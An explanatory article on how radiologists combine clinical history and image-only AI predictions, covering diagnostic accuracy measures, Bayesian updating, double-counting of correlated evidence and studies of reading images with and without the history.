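# How radiologists use clinical history and AI predictions when reading images

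## Clinical history, AI predictions and how accuracy is measured

Radiologists are physicians who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. The doctor who orders the examination normally gives them some clinical history, which can include the reason for the examination, symptoms, vital signs, laboratory results and past illnesses. Many radiologists now also see an AI prediction, which is an algorithm's estimate of the probability that a finding is present in the image. Many of these algorithms use only the image, so the radiologist often has information that the AI never received.

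Clinical history and AI predictions both provide evidence about whether a patient has a given condition, and a person or a computer must combine that evidence with what the image shows. Research on clinical history dates back to at least 1963, the year of the earliest X-ray study in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, a review by Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020). Research on clinical history and AI predictions together is recent, and it uses elementary probability theory and a few measures of accuracy.

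### From request to report

An examination starts when a doctor or other qualified clinician, the referrer, assesses a patient and fills in a request. Castillo and colleagues, writing from Australia, describe two routes the request can take. It may go first to the radiographer, who operates the X-ray machine or scanner and sends the images to the radiologist with the request. Or it may go first to the radiologist, who reads the clinical details, chooses the imaging protocol and passes the request to the radiographer. On either route, the radiologist can consult the request while interpreting the images.

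X-rays and CT scans expose the patient to radiation, so British law requires the referrer to supply enough medical data for another professional role, the practitioner, to judge whether the exposure brings a net benefit. This requirement, set out in *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017*, has little to do with reading the image. The Royal College of Radiologists' guide to the regulations, *IR(ME)R* (2026), lists what a referral should contain, including current symptoms, relevant past history, previous imaging, other illnesses and medication.

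North American guidance links clinical history to image reading more directly. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (revised 2025) says that a request should include pertinent signs and symptoms, and that a specific question can also help, because these details make it easier to choose the right study and make the report more relevant. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025) supports radiologists who insist on clinical data with every request.

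The clinical history that radiologists receive varies a good deal. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) randomized both the history and the AI prediction in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, and they reproduce some of the histories, which came from Stanford University's hospital records. One is the single word "Trauma". Another gives a woman's age, 68, and chest pain. A longer one describes a 55-year-old man with a stomach disorder who had been vomiting and retching that day, and names the three complications the referrer feared. El Hajjami, Bouktib and colleagues (2025), in *Incomplete Radiology Requests Are the Norm*, audited 400 request forms at a hospital in Marrakech and found that 67% stated the clinical purpose of the examination and 35% mentioned earlier imaging. Request forms can also contain errors. Castillo and colleagues cite a comparison of 315 requests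 with the referrers' own notes, in which incomplete or inaccurate details could have affected the interpretation in 43% of cases.

The radiologist writes a report for the referrer, who decides on treatment. In the format that the American College of Radiology suggests, the report restates the relevant clinical information, describes the findings, compares them with any earlier examinations, and answers any question the referrer asked. It ends with an "impression", which gives a specific diagnosis when possible and a list of candidate diagnoses when appropriate. For an urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung, the radiologist may telephone the referrer.

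### An opacity and a cough

On a chest X-ray, healthy lung looks dark because air lets most of the radiation through. An opacity is an area that looks whiter than it should. The *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging* (Bankier et al., 2024) defines an airspace as the part of the lung tissue that contains air, down to the tiny sacs where gas exchange happens. Radiologists use the term "airspace opacity" when material has accumulated there.

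The opacity could be fluid, pus or blood, and the image often doesn't show which. Agarwal and colleagues use this example to show how a patient's history may change the diagnosis a careful reader should favour, even when the white patch looks the same. Pus from pneumonia is the likely explanation, and a persistent cough supports it. If the patient has no cough, cancer becomes more likely, because the opacity could then be blood.

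*An Unusual Consolidation*, a case report, describes a man whose first X-ray showed a patch in the lower left lung. Drugs against blood clots had caused bleeding into the lung, which is hard to tell from infection or heart-related causes on a chest X-ray. The possible clues were partly outside the image. He was more breathless than the first X-ray would explain, and he deteriorated fast. A cough is only one of many clues to pneumonia. The review *Clinical features for diagnosis of pneumonia among adults in primary care setting* counts 25 items of history and examination that researchers have tested as signs of pneumonia on X-ray. An item can be useful without settling the diagnosis, as long as it is more common in patients with the disease than in patients without it.

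### What an image-only AI puts out

The algorithm in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues is typical of its kind. For *CheXpert*, Irvin and colleagues (2019) assembled 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients and wrote a program that labeled them by searching the accompanying radiology reports for 14 observations. They then trained neural networks to predict those labels from the X-rays. Given a new X-ray, the networks return a probability for each observation. The probabilities need not sum to 100%, because a patient can have several conditions or none.

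The network receives only the image, shrunk to 320 by 320 pixels, without the request form or any information about cough, fever or blood tests. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this largely to logistics and privacy law, because someone has to check written records by hand before researchers can use them for training. The history is therefore contextual information in their experiment, meaning information that the radiologist has but the AI lacks. Newer models can take in text together with images, as the overview *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes, so this limitation applies to particular systems and could disappear.

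Regulators have mostly approved AI tools to assist the people who read images. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, software in Britain may support the person evaluating an image but may not evaluate it on its own. In the College's example, AI marks possible fractures in an emergency department, and a trained doctor or nurse examines the complete set of images and records the conclusion.

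### Sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve

To measure the accuracy of a reading, researchers need an answer to compare it with. A biopsy or an operation sometimes provides one, but many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order follow-up tests mainly when they already suspect a problem. Studies therefore often use a diagnostic standard, which here is the averaged judgement of a panel of expert radiologists. Accuracy then means agreement with the panel, which can be wrong.

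Sensitivity is the share of patients with the finding whom the reader calls positive, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the reader calls negative. Both depend on how sure the reader wants to be before calling a patient positive.

In an invented example, a radiologist estimates the probability of an opacity in six patients. Her estimates are 80%, 60% and 40% for the three who have one, and 50%, 30% and 10% for the three who do not. If she reports an opacity when her estimate is at least 55%, she catches two of the three and raises no false alarms, so her sensitivity is 67% and her specificity is 100%. If she lowers the threshold to 40%, she catches all three but also reports an opacity in the patient without one whom she rated at 50%. Her sensitivity rises to 100% and her specificity falls to 67%, although she has learned nothing new about the patients.

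The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the finding gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The six patients form nine such pairs. The radiologist ranks eight correctly and one incorrectly, rating a patient with the finding at 40% and a patient without it at 50%. Her AUC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89, wherever she sets the threshold.

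Suppose the radiologist then reads the histories, and they only make her more suspicious, so she adds 15 percentage points to every patient's estimate. At her old threshold of 55%, she now catches all three opacities and raises one false alarm, exactly as if she had lowered the threshold to 40%. Her sensitivity has gone up, but the AUC is still 0.89. Suppose instead that the history of the patient at 40% includes fever and a persistent cough, and she raises only that patient's estimate, to 60%. All nine pairs are now in the right order, and the AUC is 1.0. Only in this second case has the history improved her discrimination, meaning her ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones. A study that reports only a rise in sensitivity doesn't show which of the two happened.

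A shift in threshold alone cannot raise both sensitivity and specificity. Castillo and colleagues list a 2014 study by Sarwar and colleagues in which both rose. Seven readers went through 226 foot X-rays twice. With a drawing that marked where the foot hurt, their sensitivity for subtle fractures rose from 67% to 73% and their specificity from 93% to 94%.

Choosing a threshold is separate from discriminating well, and reasonable people choose differently. In the decision model that Agarwal and colleagues use, a radiologist should call a finding when its odds exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. Someone who thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm should act at odds of one to four, a probability of 20%. Agarwal and colleagues used the follow-up recommendations in their experiment to estimate the ratios their radiologists seemed to apply. For the two main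 findings, the median ratio was about 0.49, a threshold near 33%, and the middle half of the estimated thresholds ran from about 21% to 56%. Two equally skilled radiologists with thresholds that far apart can have quite different sensitivities.

The AUC doesn't measure calibration, which is whether findings given an 80% probability, for example, are present 80% of the time. The AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so a reader who halved every probability would keep the same score. Calibration matters whenever the probabilities are used in calculations.

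### Bayes' rule in log-odds

Bayes' rule describes how a probability should change when new evidence comes in. It takes its simplest form with odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The strength of the new evidence is its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the finding is present than if it is absent. The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

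log-odds after the image = log-odds from the history + log of the image's likelihood ratio

*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* gives likelihood ratios for pneumonia of 2.6 for a positive chest X-ray and 0.3 for a negative one. A test with a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 70% would have about these ratios, since 0.79/0.30 is 2.6 and 0.21/0.70 is 0.3. Suppose one patient's history suggests a 20% chance of pneumonia, and the history of another, who has a fever and a bad cough, suggests 50%. These starting probabilities are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

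| Probability from the history | Log-odds | X-ray | Log of likelihood ratio | Sum | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.39 | positive | +0.96 | −0.43 | 39% |
| 20% | −1.39 | negative | −1.20 | −2.59 | 7% |
| 50% | 0 | positive | +0.96 | +0.96 | 72% |
| 50% | 0 | negative | −1.20 | −1.20 | 23% |

After the same positive X-ray, one patient has a 39% probability of being ill and the other has a 72% probability. The first patient's probability is still lower than the second's was before the X-ray. The estimate also depends on how much weight the reader gives the image. Practitioners in the same study answered as though a positive X-ray had a likelihood ratio of 4.8, which would put the first patient at 55% instead of 39%, making illness more likely than not.

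An AI prediction is a probability, so it must be converted to a likelihood ratio before it can be used in this sum. If an algorithm is well calibrated in a population where 10% of patients have a finding, an output of 40% raises the odds of the finding from 0.11 to 0.67. That is a likelihood ratio of 6, which is fairly strong evidence for the finding even though the output is below 50%.

### Two readings of one image

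Adding log-odds is valid only when the pieces of evidence are independent both among patients who have the finding and among patients who do not. Within each group, knowing one piece must not help predict the other. A cough and an X-ray come reasonably close to this because they are different observations made in different ways, although a severe infection might well produce both a worse cough and a larger opacity.

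The radiologist's impression of the X-ray and the AI prediction are much less independent, since both come from the same image. A rib shadow that looks like an opacity may make both wrong, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

In the extreme case, the AI exactly duplicates the radiologist's judgement. If the radiologist calls the X-ray of the patient with a 20% starting probability positive, the probability rises to 39%. The AI then calls it positive too, which adds no information, so the probability should stay at 39%. Someone who treats the AI's call as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 2.6 again and wrongly arrives at 63%.

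Actual algorithms pick up some things the radiologist missed, but they also repeat much that the radiologist already took into account. Agarwal and colleagues found this overlap in their data. Even among cases with the same answer under the diagnostic standard, radiologists who had not seen the AI prediction gave higher probabilities where the AI did. The correct adjustment is therefore the likelihood ratio of the AI prediction among patients whose X-rays made the same impression on the radiologist. This ratio is usually smaller than the one the AI prediction would have by itself, and the radiologist can't determine it from the prediction on the screen.

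### Who should combine the sources

There are three main ways to use radiologists and AI predictions together. In the first, the radiologist sees the image, the history and the AI prediction and forms a single judgement from them. In the second, statistical pooling, the radiologist records a separate reading, and a formula such as logistic regression (a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome) combines it with the other sources. In the third, delegation, a rule assigns each case to the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the AI prediction.

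## The case for showing the radiologist everything

Radiologists who read an image with the request beside them already combine sources, and an AI prediction on the same screen adds one more. One argument for showing them everything is that someone who reasons well shouldn't expect more information to make their decisions worse, since they can ignore whatever is useless. Another, specific to images, is that the history affects what a radiologist sees. Someone who knows that a patient's foot hurts at the base of the little toe will look hard at that bone, and may find a crack they would otherwise have missed. If so, the radiologist needs the history before reading the image, because no formula applied afterwards can recover a fracture that nobody saw.

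### Why free information should not hurt

The statistician I. J. Good published the standard proof of the general claim in 1967, but the idea is older. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces it to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. The proof compares deciding now with deciding after seeing the new information. Let u(a) be how well act a turns out, and let x be whatever that information turns out to be.

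value of deciding now = max over acts of E[u(a)]

value of looking first = E over x of ( max over acts of E[u(a) | x] )

Deciding after seeing x can't have a lower expected value than deciding now. Someone who has seen x can still ignore it and choose the act they would have chosen without it, which has the same expected value as deciding now. Choosing the best act for each x does at least as well, and it does better if there is any chance that x changes the choice for the better.

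Suppose a clinic sees the invented pneumonia patients from the introduction, 1,000 whose histories suggest a 20% chance of pneumonia and 1,000 whose histories suggest 50%. Its X-rays have a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 70%. A reader without the histories has to start at the average, 35%, for every patient. A positive X-ray raises that to about 58%, and a negative one lowers it to about 14%. A reader with the histories ends up at 39% after a positive X-ray and 7% after a negative one for patients in the first group, and at 72% and 23% for patients in the second.

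If the radiologist diagnoses pneumonia whenever its probability is above 33%, the histories change none of her decisions, because she diagnoses it in exactly the patients with positive X-rays either way. If she thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, her threshold is 20%, and the histories lead her to also diagnose pneumonia in the 455 patients who have a fever, a bad cough and a negative X-ray. Of these, 105 have pneumonia and 350 do not. She therefore avoids 105 misses, which she considers as bad as 420 false alarms, in exchange for 350 false alarms. Her AUC rises from about 0.75 to 0.81 with either threshold, because the histories let her rank the patients more finely.

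The proof assumes that getting the information takes no money, time or effort, that the reader updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule, and that looking doesn't change the facts she is deciding about. The philosopher Wheeler describes the usual view that apparent exceptions involve a hidden downside to learning. For clinical history, the obvious downside is the extra reading time, which is small. In a 1990 study of chest X-rays by Cooperstein and colleagues, readers took 6.5 seconds longer on average when they had the history. Good's version also assumes that the reader learns something for certain, but she rarely can from a faint shadow or a probability on a screen. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 2022) extends the result to uncertain information.

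None of this shows that radiologists actually update by Bayes' rule. It does give a reason to expect the clinical history to help them and, when it doesn't, to look for an error in their reasoning or a drawback to using the history.

### Reviews of reading with and without the history

Researchers usually test the value of the history by having the same people read the same images twice, weeks or months apart, once with the history and once without. Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, gathered 16 articles with this design. Eleven compared areas under ROC curves, and five compared only sensitivity and specificity. Overall, readers were more accurate with clinical information, and no article reported a significant loss of accuracy. In some articles, sensitivity rose with no loss of specificity, which can't be explained only by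 readers lowering their threshold for calling an image abnormal.

Ten of the articles used real histories. In the other six, the researchers made up plausible histories, and the gains were larger. This is unsurprising, because a researcher who knows what is on the film can write a history that fits it, while a real history may be a single word. The smaller gains are probably the better guide to what happens in a hospital.

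Castillo and colleagues searched again in 2019, with looser criteria, and kept 20 studies, 16 of them about accuracy. They concluded that clinical information improves accuracy, confidence and clinical relevance without much effect on reading time. The studies were mixed, though. In one, radiologists rated whether technologists' added notes had been important in 250 examinations, and thought so in 173, but nobody scored the readings against a diagnostic standard. The median score on a nine-point quality scale was 4, and the only study with a control group scored highest, with 7.

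Castillo and colleagues' overall conclusion is also slightly more favourable than their data. They describe six studies with ROC curves as showing improvement, from minimal to significant, but their table shows that overall performance fell slightly in one of the six. In that study, some histories contradicted what was on children's chest X-rays.

Kehn Yapp and colleagues at the University of Sydney did a third review. Stempniak's *Having a patient’s detailed clinical history improves radiologists’ diagnostic imaging interpretation* reports that they started with 85,733 papers, read 42 and kept 22. They dropped twelve that had no diagnostic standard and eight in which the readers hadn't read images both with and without the history. Performance improved with the history in 15 of the 22 studies. Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?*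 adds that six studies found no significant change and one found a decrease.

The count of fifteen to one is lopsided, but it gives a study of 40 films the same weight as a study of 247 and leaves out how large the gains were. The three reviews also don't independently confirm one another, since more than half of the studies that Castillo and colleagues found date from before 2000, so all three teams could have found them. Irwig, Macaskill and colleagues warn in *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* that simple comparisons of reading with and without prior information can mislead.

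The newer studies are harder to reconcile with this position. Stempniak reports that the more recent analyses in the Sydney review accounted for the location of each abnormality and allowed for several per image. In those analyses, readers with the history had higher sensitivity, lower specificity and no significant change in overall performance. Without location scoring, a reader who mistakes a rib shadow for a nodule still gets credit for calling the film abnormal if there is a real nodule elsewhere. Location scoring removes that credit, and some of the measured benefit of having the history seems to disappear as a result.

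In nearly all of the reviewed experiments, radiologists did as well or better with the history than without it, though the average gain with real histories is smaller than the most quoted studies suggest.

### Large gains, small gains and none

The studies differ a great deal, with the clearest gains in injuries to the limbs. Rickett, Finlay and Jagger (1992), in *The importance of clinical details when reporting accident and emergency radiographs*, showed 50 sets of X-rays to two emergency doctors and five radiologists. Thirty sets contained subtle fractures and 20 were controls. Each reader had the history and the exact site of the symptoms for half of the sets, and six months later read them all again with the halves reversed. This design stops practice or memory from favouring one condition.

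With the details, correct readings rose from 72.3% to 80.3% overall and from 68.1% to 81.4% in the fracture group. Seven readers and 30 fractures make 210 readings, so the second pair of percentages means 143 correct readings without the details and 171 with them, a gain of 28. The overall totals in Castillo and colleagues are 253 and 281, also a gain of 28. The controls must therefore have stayed at 110 correct out of 140. The readers found more fractures and raised no more false alarms on the healthy limbs, so they had not simply become quicker to call a break. (The abstract has every reader improving. Castillo and colleagues have all but one.)

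*Impact of clinical history on film interpretation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 1992) reports a gain of about the same size on a broader set of films. Three pairs of residents, who are doctors still in specialist training, and one pair of qualified radiologists read 55 normal cases and 54 abnormal ones, which had 136 abnormalities between them. Their mean AUC was 0.75 without the history and 0.84 with it. This means that, given one normal and one abnormal case, they rated the normal one as more likely to be abnormal 25% of the time without the history and 16% of the time with it.

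The study's design may have inflated that figure. The radiologists all read the films without the history first and with it a month later, so some of the improvement could come from having seen the films before. They also got the patient's chart along with the request, which is more than a busy radiologist would normally open.

McNeil, Hanley and Funkenstein (1983), in *Paired receiver operating characteristic curves*, found a smaller change where readers were already very good. Four readers read 89 head CT scans, first knowing only the patient's age and sex, and some weeks later with the full neurological history. The average area under the ROC curve rose from 94.4% to 97.7%. The improvement is small, as McNeil and colleagues say, but it more than halved the share of wrongly ordered pairs. Here too, the reading without the history always came first.

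Other studies found no significant effect from giving readers the history. In the largest, by Cooperstein and colleagues, five readers interpreted 247 chest X-rays with and without the history, and their readings were compared with a diagnostic standard set by a group of 20 radiologists. Castillo and colleagues report no significant difference for any of the abnormalities, which included interstitial disease (disease of the lung's supporting tissue), nodules and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). A gain as large as Song's would probably have shown up in 247 films. One possible reason for the result is that the history was general. Another is that readers who must rate every film for a pneumothorax will look for one whether or not the request mentions it.

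A 1996 study by von Kummer and colleagues fits the second explanation. Six readers looked for signs of stroke on 45 head CT scans, knowing from the start that the scans came from stroke patients. The only extra information they were given was which side of the body was weak, and it made no significant difference. However, the two readings were only 30 minutes apart, so the readers may well have remembered their first answers.

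How much clinical history helps also seems to depend on how visible the disease is. Mullins and colleagues (2002) compared radiology reports with the final diagnosis at discharge. When the request mentioned a possible stroke, readers detected 52% of strokes on CT, against 38% when it didn't. On MRI, which shows early strokes far better, sensitivity was about 95% either way. The two groups were different patients, so the strokes may have been more obvious when the request mentioned stroke. That would not explain why the difference appeared only on CT, unless sensitivity on MRI was already too high to improve. In a 1988 experiment on 44 chest X-rays, a tentative diagnosis helped readers find more complex lesions but made no difference for simple nodules.

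Experience may also affect how much the history helps. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, a study of cancer patients, the resident gained more from the history than the experienced radiologists did, but the study compared only one resident with two experienced radiologists. Song and colleagues advise residents, especially beginners, to obtain the history whenever they read images.

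### Before the first look or after it

A clinical history can make a reading more accurate in two ways. It can change where the radiologist looks and what she looks for, so that she finds things she would have missed. It can also change how she interprets something she has already found, as when a cough makes pneumonia the likely explanation of a white patch. In the log-odds sum from the introduction, guided search changes the image term, because she gets stronger evidence from the same film, while reinterpretation changes the starting term.

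This distinction affects whether the radiologist or a computer should combine the history with the image. Yapp and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to reinterpretation. In the account that Health Imaging quotes, the history sets a starting probability, which the radiologist then combines with the image. If the history did only this, the order would make no difference. A hospital could withhold the history from the radiologist, record an independent reading and have a computer combine it with the starting probability later.

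Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1994), in *Influence of clinical history on perception of abnormalities in pediatric radiographs*, tested the order directly. Nine readers went through 64 chest and abdominal X-rays of children three times, with four months between readings. They read once with only the child's age and sex, once with the history before they saw the film, and once with the same history after they had inspected it. Castillo and colleagues give the accuracy scores, from an ROC analysis:

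| When the reader received the history | Accuracy | Gain over no history |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.675 | – |
| After inspecting the film | 0.693 | 0.018 |
| Before seeing the film | 0.745 | 0.070 |

Receiving the history before looking at the images was significantly better than receiving it afterwards or not at all. The gain from receiving it afterwards was too small to distinguish from chance. About three quarters of the benefit depended on having the history in mind while looking.

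This is the best single piece of evidence for showing the radiologist the history, because it explains why a later correction might not be enough. The evidence is limited, though, because the readers were detecting abnormalities. A task about the cause of a plainly visible opacity would leave more room for reinterpretation, which produced the whole rise in AUC from 0.75 to 0.81 in the invented clinic above. A late history could also have failed to help because readers were reluctant to revise an opinion they had already formed, in which case adding the history by formula might have helped more. But a formula can't go back to the film, so it can't recover the part of the 0.070 that came from better searching.

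Other studies show how strongly a question in the request directs attention. In a 2010 study, six readers looked at 79 MRI scans of the neck. When the request included a question about the vertebral arteries, which run up through the neck bones to the brain, the readers described the disease in every report on a diseased artery. Without the question, they described it in none. In a study of abdominal X-rays of children, radiologists reported the position of a feeding tube in 134 of 141 cases when the request included a question about it and in 4 of 13 when it didn't. A tube is hard to miss, so this result partly reflects what radiologists choose to write down. The artery result is more telling, because leaving out a diseased artery is an error whether the reader missed the disease or saw it and didn't report it.

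A patient's own account can also help radiologists find the cause of symptoms. Doshi and colleagues (2017) had two radiologists read 100 CT scans of patients with abdominal pain, then read them again six weeks later with questionnaires in which the patients described their symptoms, past operations and the location of the pain. On the second reading, one radiologist identified the cause in seven more cases and the other in four more. Both were also more confident, though greater confidence is useful only if the extra answers are right.

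*Interpreting mammograms* (University of Washington, 1996) recommended that radiologists form a preliminary conclusion before reading the history, because an alarming history could lead to needless tests. It still recommended having the history available every time, partly because knowing about a lump or a symptom helps the radiologist choose which extra views to take. A calculation that adds the history after the reading cannot replace this use, because the history affects which images are taken.

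### What radiologists mention when they think aloud

Most of the experiments above are decades old and used a handful of readers. A much larger recent dataset, *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how often radiologists draw on the history now. It contains 103,592 spoken interpretations of 50,312 chest X-rays by 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries, who traced the regions they were considering with the cursor as they spoke.

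For about 82% of the images, the original hospital report contained some clinical context: the history, the reason for the examination, the patient's age and sex, or references to earlier images. Readers mentioned this context in 54.9% of their interpretations of those images. The rate hardly varied with seniority, from 53.6% among qualified radiologists to 56.8% among second-year residents. Readers may have used the context without mentioning it, so these figures are closer to a minimum for how often they used it.

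Interpretations that mentioned the context matched the original report 29.4% of the time, compared with 24.9% for those that didn't. The difference was 16.0 percentage points for pneumothorax, 5.9 for an enlarged heart, 3.9 for lung opacity and −0.8 for fluid around the lungs. The other ten categories showed no significant difference. Sharma and colleagues note that the three findings with a benefit are often named or strongly implied in the request, for instance when a patient becomes breathless after a procedure that can puncture the lung. Pneumonia is among the ten without a significant difference, which is surprising if a cough is as useful a clue as the textbook example suggests. These readers also agreed poorly with one another about pneumonia, so a real benefit might be hard to detect.

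These results show only an association, because nobody assigned readers to use or ignore the history. Readers who mentioned it may have been more careful in other ways or had easier images. To account for differences between images, Sharma and colleagues compared readers of the same image, one who mentioned the context and one who didn't. Across 25,666 such images, the advantage shrank from 4.5 points to 1.38. Mentioning the context was associated with a better match in 29.4% of the images and a worse one in 26.7%.

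Even 1.38 points may be an overestimate. Readers could open the original report in a side panel after about two minutes of independent interpretation, and the median interpretation took more than five minutes. The report contained the clinical context, but the researchers also scored the interpretations against it, so a reader who opened it could see the history and the answer together. *CheXthought* is therefore good evidence that radiologists talk about the history a great deal, but weak evidence that doing so makes them more accurate.

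### Adding the AI prediction

The argument for also showing the AI prediction starts from Good's proof. The prediction takes only a glance to read, and a radiologist who finds it unhelpful can ignore it. It may also guide the search, much as a referrer's question does. If the AI gives a high probability of pneumothorax, the radiologist has a reason to check the edge of the lung again for the thin line that marks a collapse.

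The radiologist can correct the AI when it lacks the patient's history. Suppose an image-only algorithm is perfectly calibrated for the invented clinic. It gives every positive X-ray a probability of 58%, because it can't distinguish a patient with a fever and a bad cough from one without. The radiologist has read both requests, so she can raise the probability to 72% for the first patient and lower it to 39% for the second. She can also recognize that a suspicious area on the film is a skin fold or the trace of an old operation. The algorithm can't make either correction alone, but without it she would miss any findings that only it had detected.

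This argument holds only if radiologists can reject a wrong suggestion, and an old experiment offers some evidence that they can. In *Tentative diagnoses facilitate the detection of diverse lesions in chest radiographs*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1986) gave readers a possible diagnosis with each film. When the suggestion was right, readers found more abnormalities than they did without one. When it was plausible but wrong, they made very few false-positive reports and reported the real abnormalities as accurately as they did without a suggestion. Berbaum and colleagues concluded that the right history improves perception and doesn't merely change the decision.

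If radiologists treated AI predictions the same way, showing them the predictions would help when the AI was right and do little harm when it was wrong. But the study was small, with six readers and 43 films, and Castillo and colleagues left it out of their review because they thought it was unclear about cause and effect and measured outcomes unreliably. A suggested diagnosis also differs from a probability computed from the same image the radiologist is reading.

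That last difference is the most likely to undermine the argument, because Good's proof applies only to a reader who gives the new information its proper weight. In the introduction's example, a radiologist who counted the same evidence twice arrived at a probability of 63% instead of 39%. If she treats whenever the probability is above 50%, she now treats a patient she would rightly have left untreated, and she would have done better without the prediction.

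## The case for reading without the history and combining by formula

Doctors can double-count the clinical history too. A radiologist who has read "fever and cough" on the request may see pneumonia in a faint shadow that she would otherwise have dismissed. She then reports it as a finding on the film, although she based it partly on the history, and the treating doctor, who already knows about the fever, counts it again. The proposed remedy is for the radiologist to read the film blind, meaning without the history, and for a formula to combine her reading with the history afterward.

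Irwig and colleagues called the choice between blind and informed reading controversial. They said the history might do harm because it may lead readers to make too much or too little of what is on the image, and because readers may combine it badly with what they see. Good's proof does not rule out either problem. The log-odds sum even seems to favour a blind reading, because it requires the likelihood ratio of the image alone.

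### Counting the history twice

Suppose that 20% of the patients a clinic sends for a chest X-ray have pneumonia, which is odds of 0.25. One patient has a high fever and a bad cough, a combination four times as likely with pneumonia as without it. His X-ray shows a faint shadow, which is 1.5 times as likely with pneumonia as without it. These numbers are invented.

| Evidence counted | Odds of pneumonia | Probability |
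|---|---|---|
| Film only | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 | 27% |
| Film once, history once | 0.25 × 4 × 1.5 = 1.5 | 60% |
| Film once, history twice | 0.25 × 4 × 4 × 1.5 = 6 | 86% |

The radiologist has the request, combines the history and the film correctly, and reports a probability of 60%. The treating doctor has already put the patient at 50% from the history, which is odds of 1, and she assumes that the report describes only the film. A typical patient has odds of 0.25 and a probability of 60% is odds of 1.5, so she infers that the film raised the odds sixfold. She multiplies her own odds by six and arrives at 86%. After a blind reading, the radiologist would have reported 27%. The doctor would then have calculated the film's true likelihood ratio, 1.5, and arrived at 60%.

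She could also get the right answer by accepting the radiologist's 60% unchanged. But she has examined the patient and often knows things that weren't on the request form, so she has good reason to adjust the estimate. To do that properly, she would need to know which parts of the history the radiologist had already used and how much they had affected the estimate, which she can't learn from a report that reads "probable pneumonia".

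### Findings on ambiguous films

The doctor might try to get round this by ignoring the radiologist's conclusion and using only the findings in the report. That works only if the history hasn't influenced the findings as well. Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992) tested whether it had in *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, using 50 chest X-rays of children, half with bronchiolitis, a viral infection of the small airways, and half with healthy lungs. Four expert radiologists marked five features of the disease, such as overinflated lungs, as present, absent or equivocal, and rated how likely bronchiolitis was.

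Each clear film came with a history that fitted it. For each of the 26 ambiguous films, two of the radiologists received a history suggesting bronchiolitis, "fever, cough, and tachypnea" (rapid breathing), and the other two received "preoperative screen in a well child". On the ambiguous films of healthy children, the radiologists reported a given feature 28% of the time on average with the bronchiolitis history and 14% with the well-child history. On the ambiguous films of sick children, the history made no significant difference. First-year residents who repeated the experiment were about as easily influenced as the experts.

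So the findings in a report can contain some of the history too. *Effect of Clinical History on the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs* (Babcook, Norman and Coblentz, 1993) seems to describe the same experiment and draws a stronger conclusion, that radiologists given a history of bronchiolitis apparently see its features even on normal films. According to Castillo and colleagues, overall performance fell slightly in this study.

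The stronger conclusion is doubtful, because the experiment compared two histories with each other, not with a reading without any history. Three radiologists who had earlier read the same films without a history also reported features on the normal ones, up to 30% of the time for the most common feature. Compared with those readings, the bronchiolitis history seems to have added few false findings, and the well-child history seems to have reduced them. Norman and colleagues say they have no evidence that the bronchiolitis history produced more false positives than no history. When they counted only features marked as definitely present, the effect on the experts was no longer statistically significant.

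The researchers also made the histories of the ambiguous films worthless by matching them with healthy and sick children alike, so radiologists who gave them any weight could only do worse. Norman and colleagues add that radiologists normally receive valid histories, so they see no reason to think it improper for a history to influence which features radiologists report.

In a 1981 chest X-ray study by Doubilet and Herman, which Castillo and colleagues summarize, suggestive histories both helped and misled readers. Readers found 38% of the abnormalities when the history was unrelated to them and 84% when it suggested them. They also made nine false-positive reports, all of findings the history had suggested. The study used only seven cases, which contained eight abnormalities.

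### Mammograms with real and false histories

Elmore and colleagues (1997) looked for this influence using mostly real histories. The University of Washington's advice to form a preliminary conclusion first draws on their study. Ten radiologists with 18 months to 20 years of experience reading mammograms read films of the same 100 women twice, five months apart. For 50 of the women, they had the detailed history at the first reading and only the woman's age at the second, and for the other 50 the order was reversed. Nobody told the radiologists that they were seeing the same films again or what the study was measuring. Eighteen of the women had breast cancer.

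The researchers called a history "alerting" if it mentioned breast cancer in the family or a symptom the woman had noticed, such as a lump or nipple discharge. The history didn't change overall diagnostic accuracy, but it did change the recommendations for further tests. Radiologists recommended more tests for women without cancer when the history was alerting, and fewer for women with cancer when it was not. The university's press release quotes Elmore as saying that the history makes radiologists "much less accurate", which goes further than the published result.

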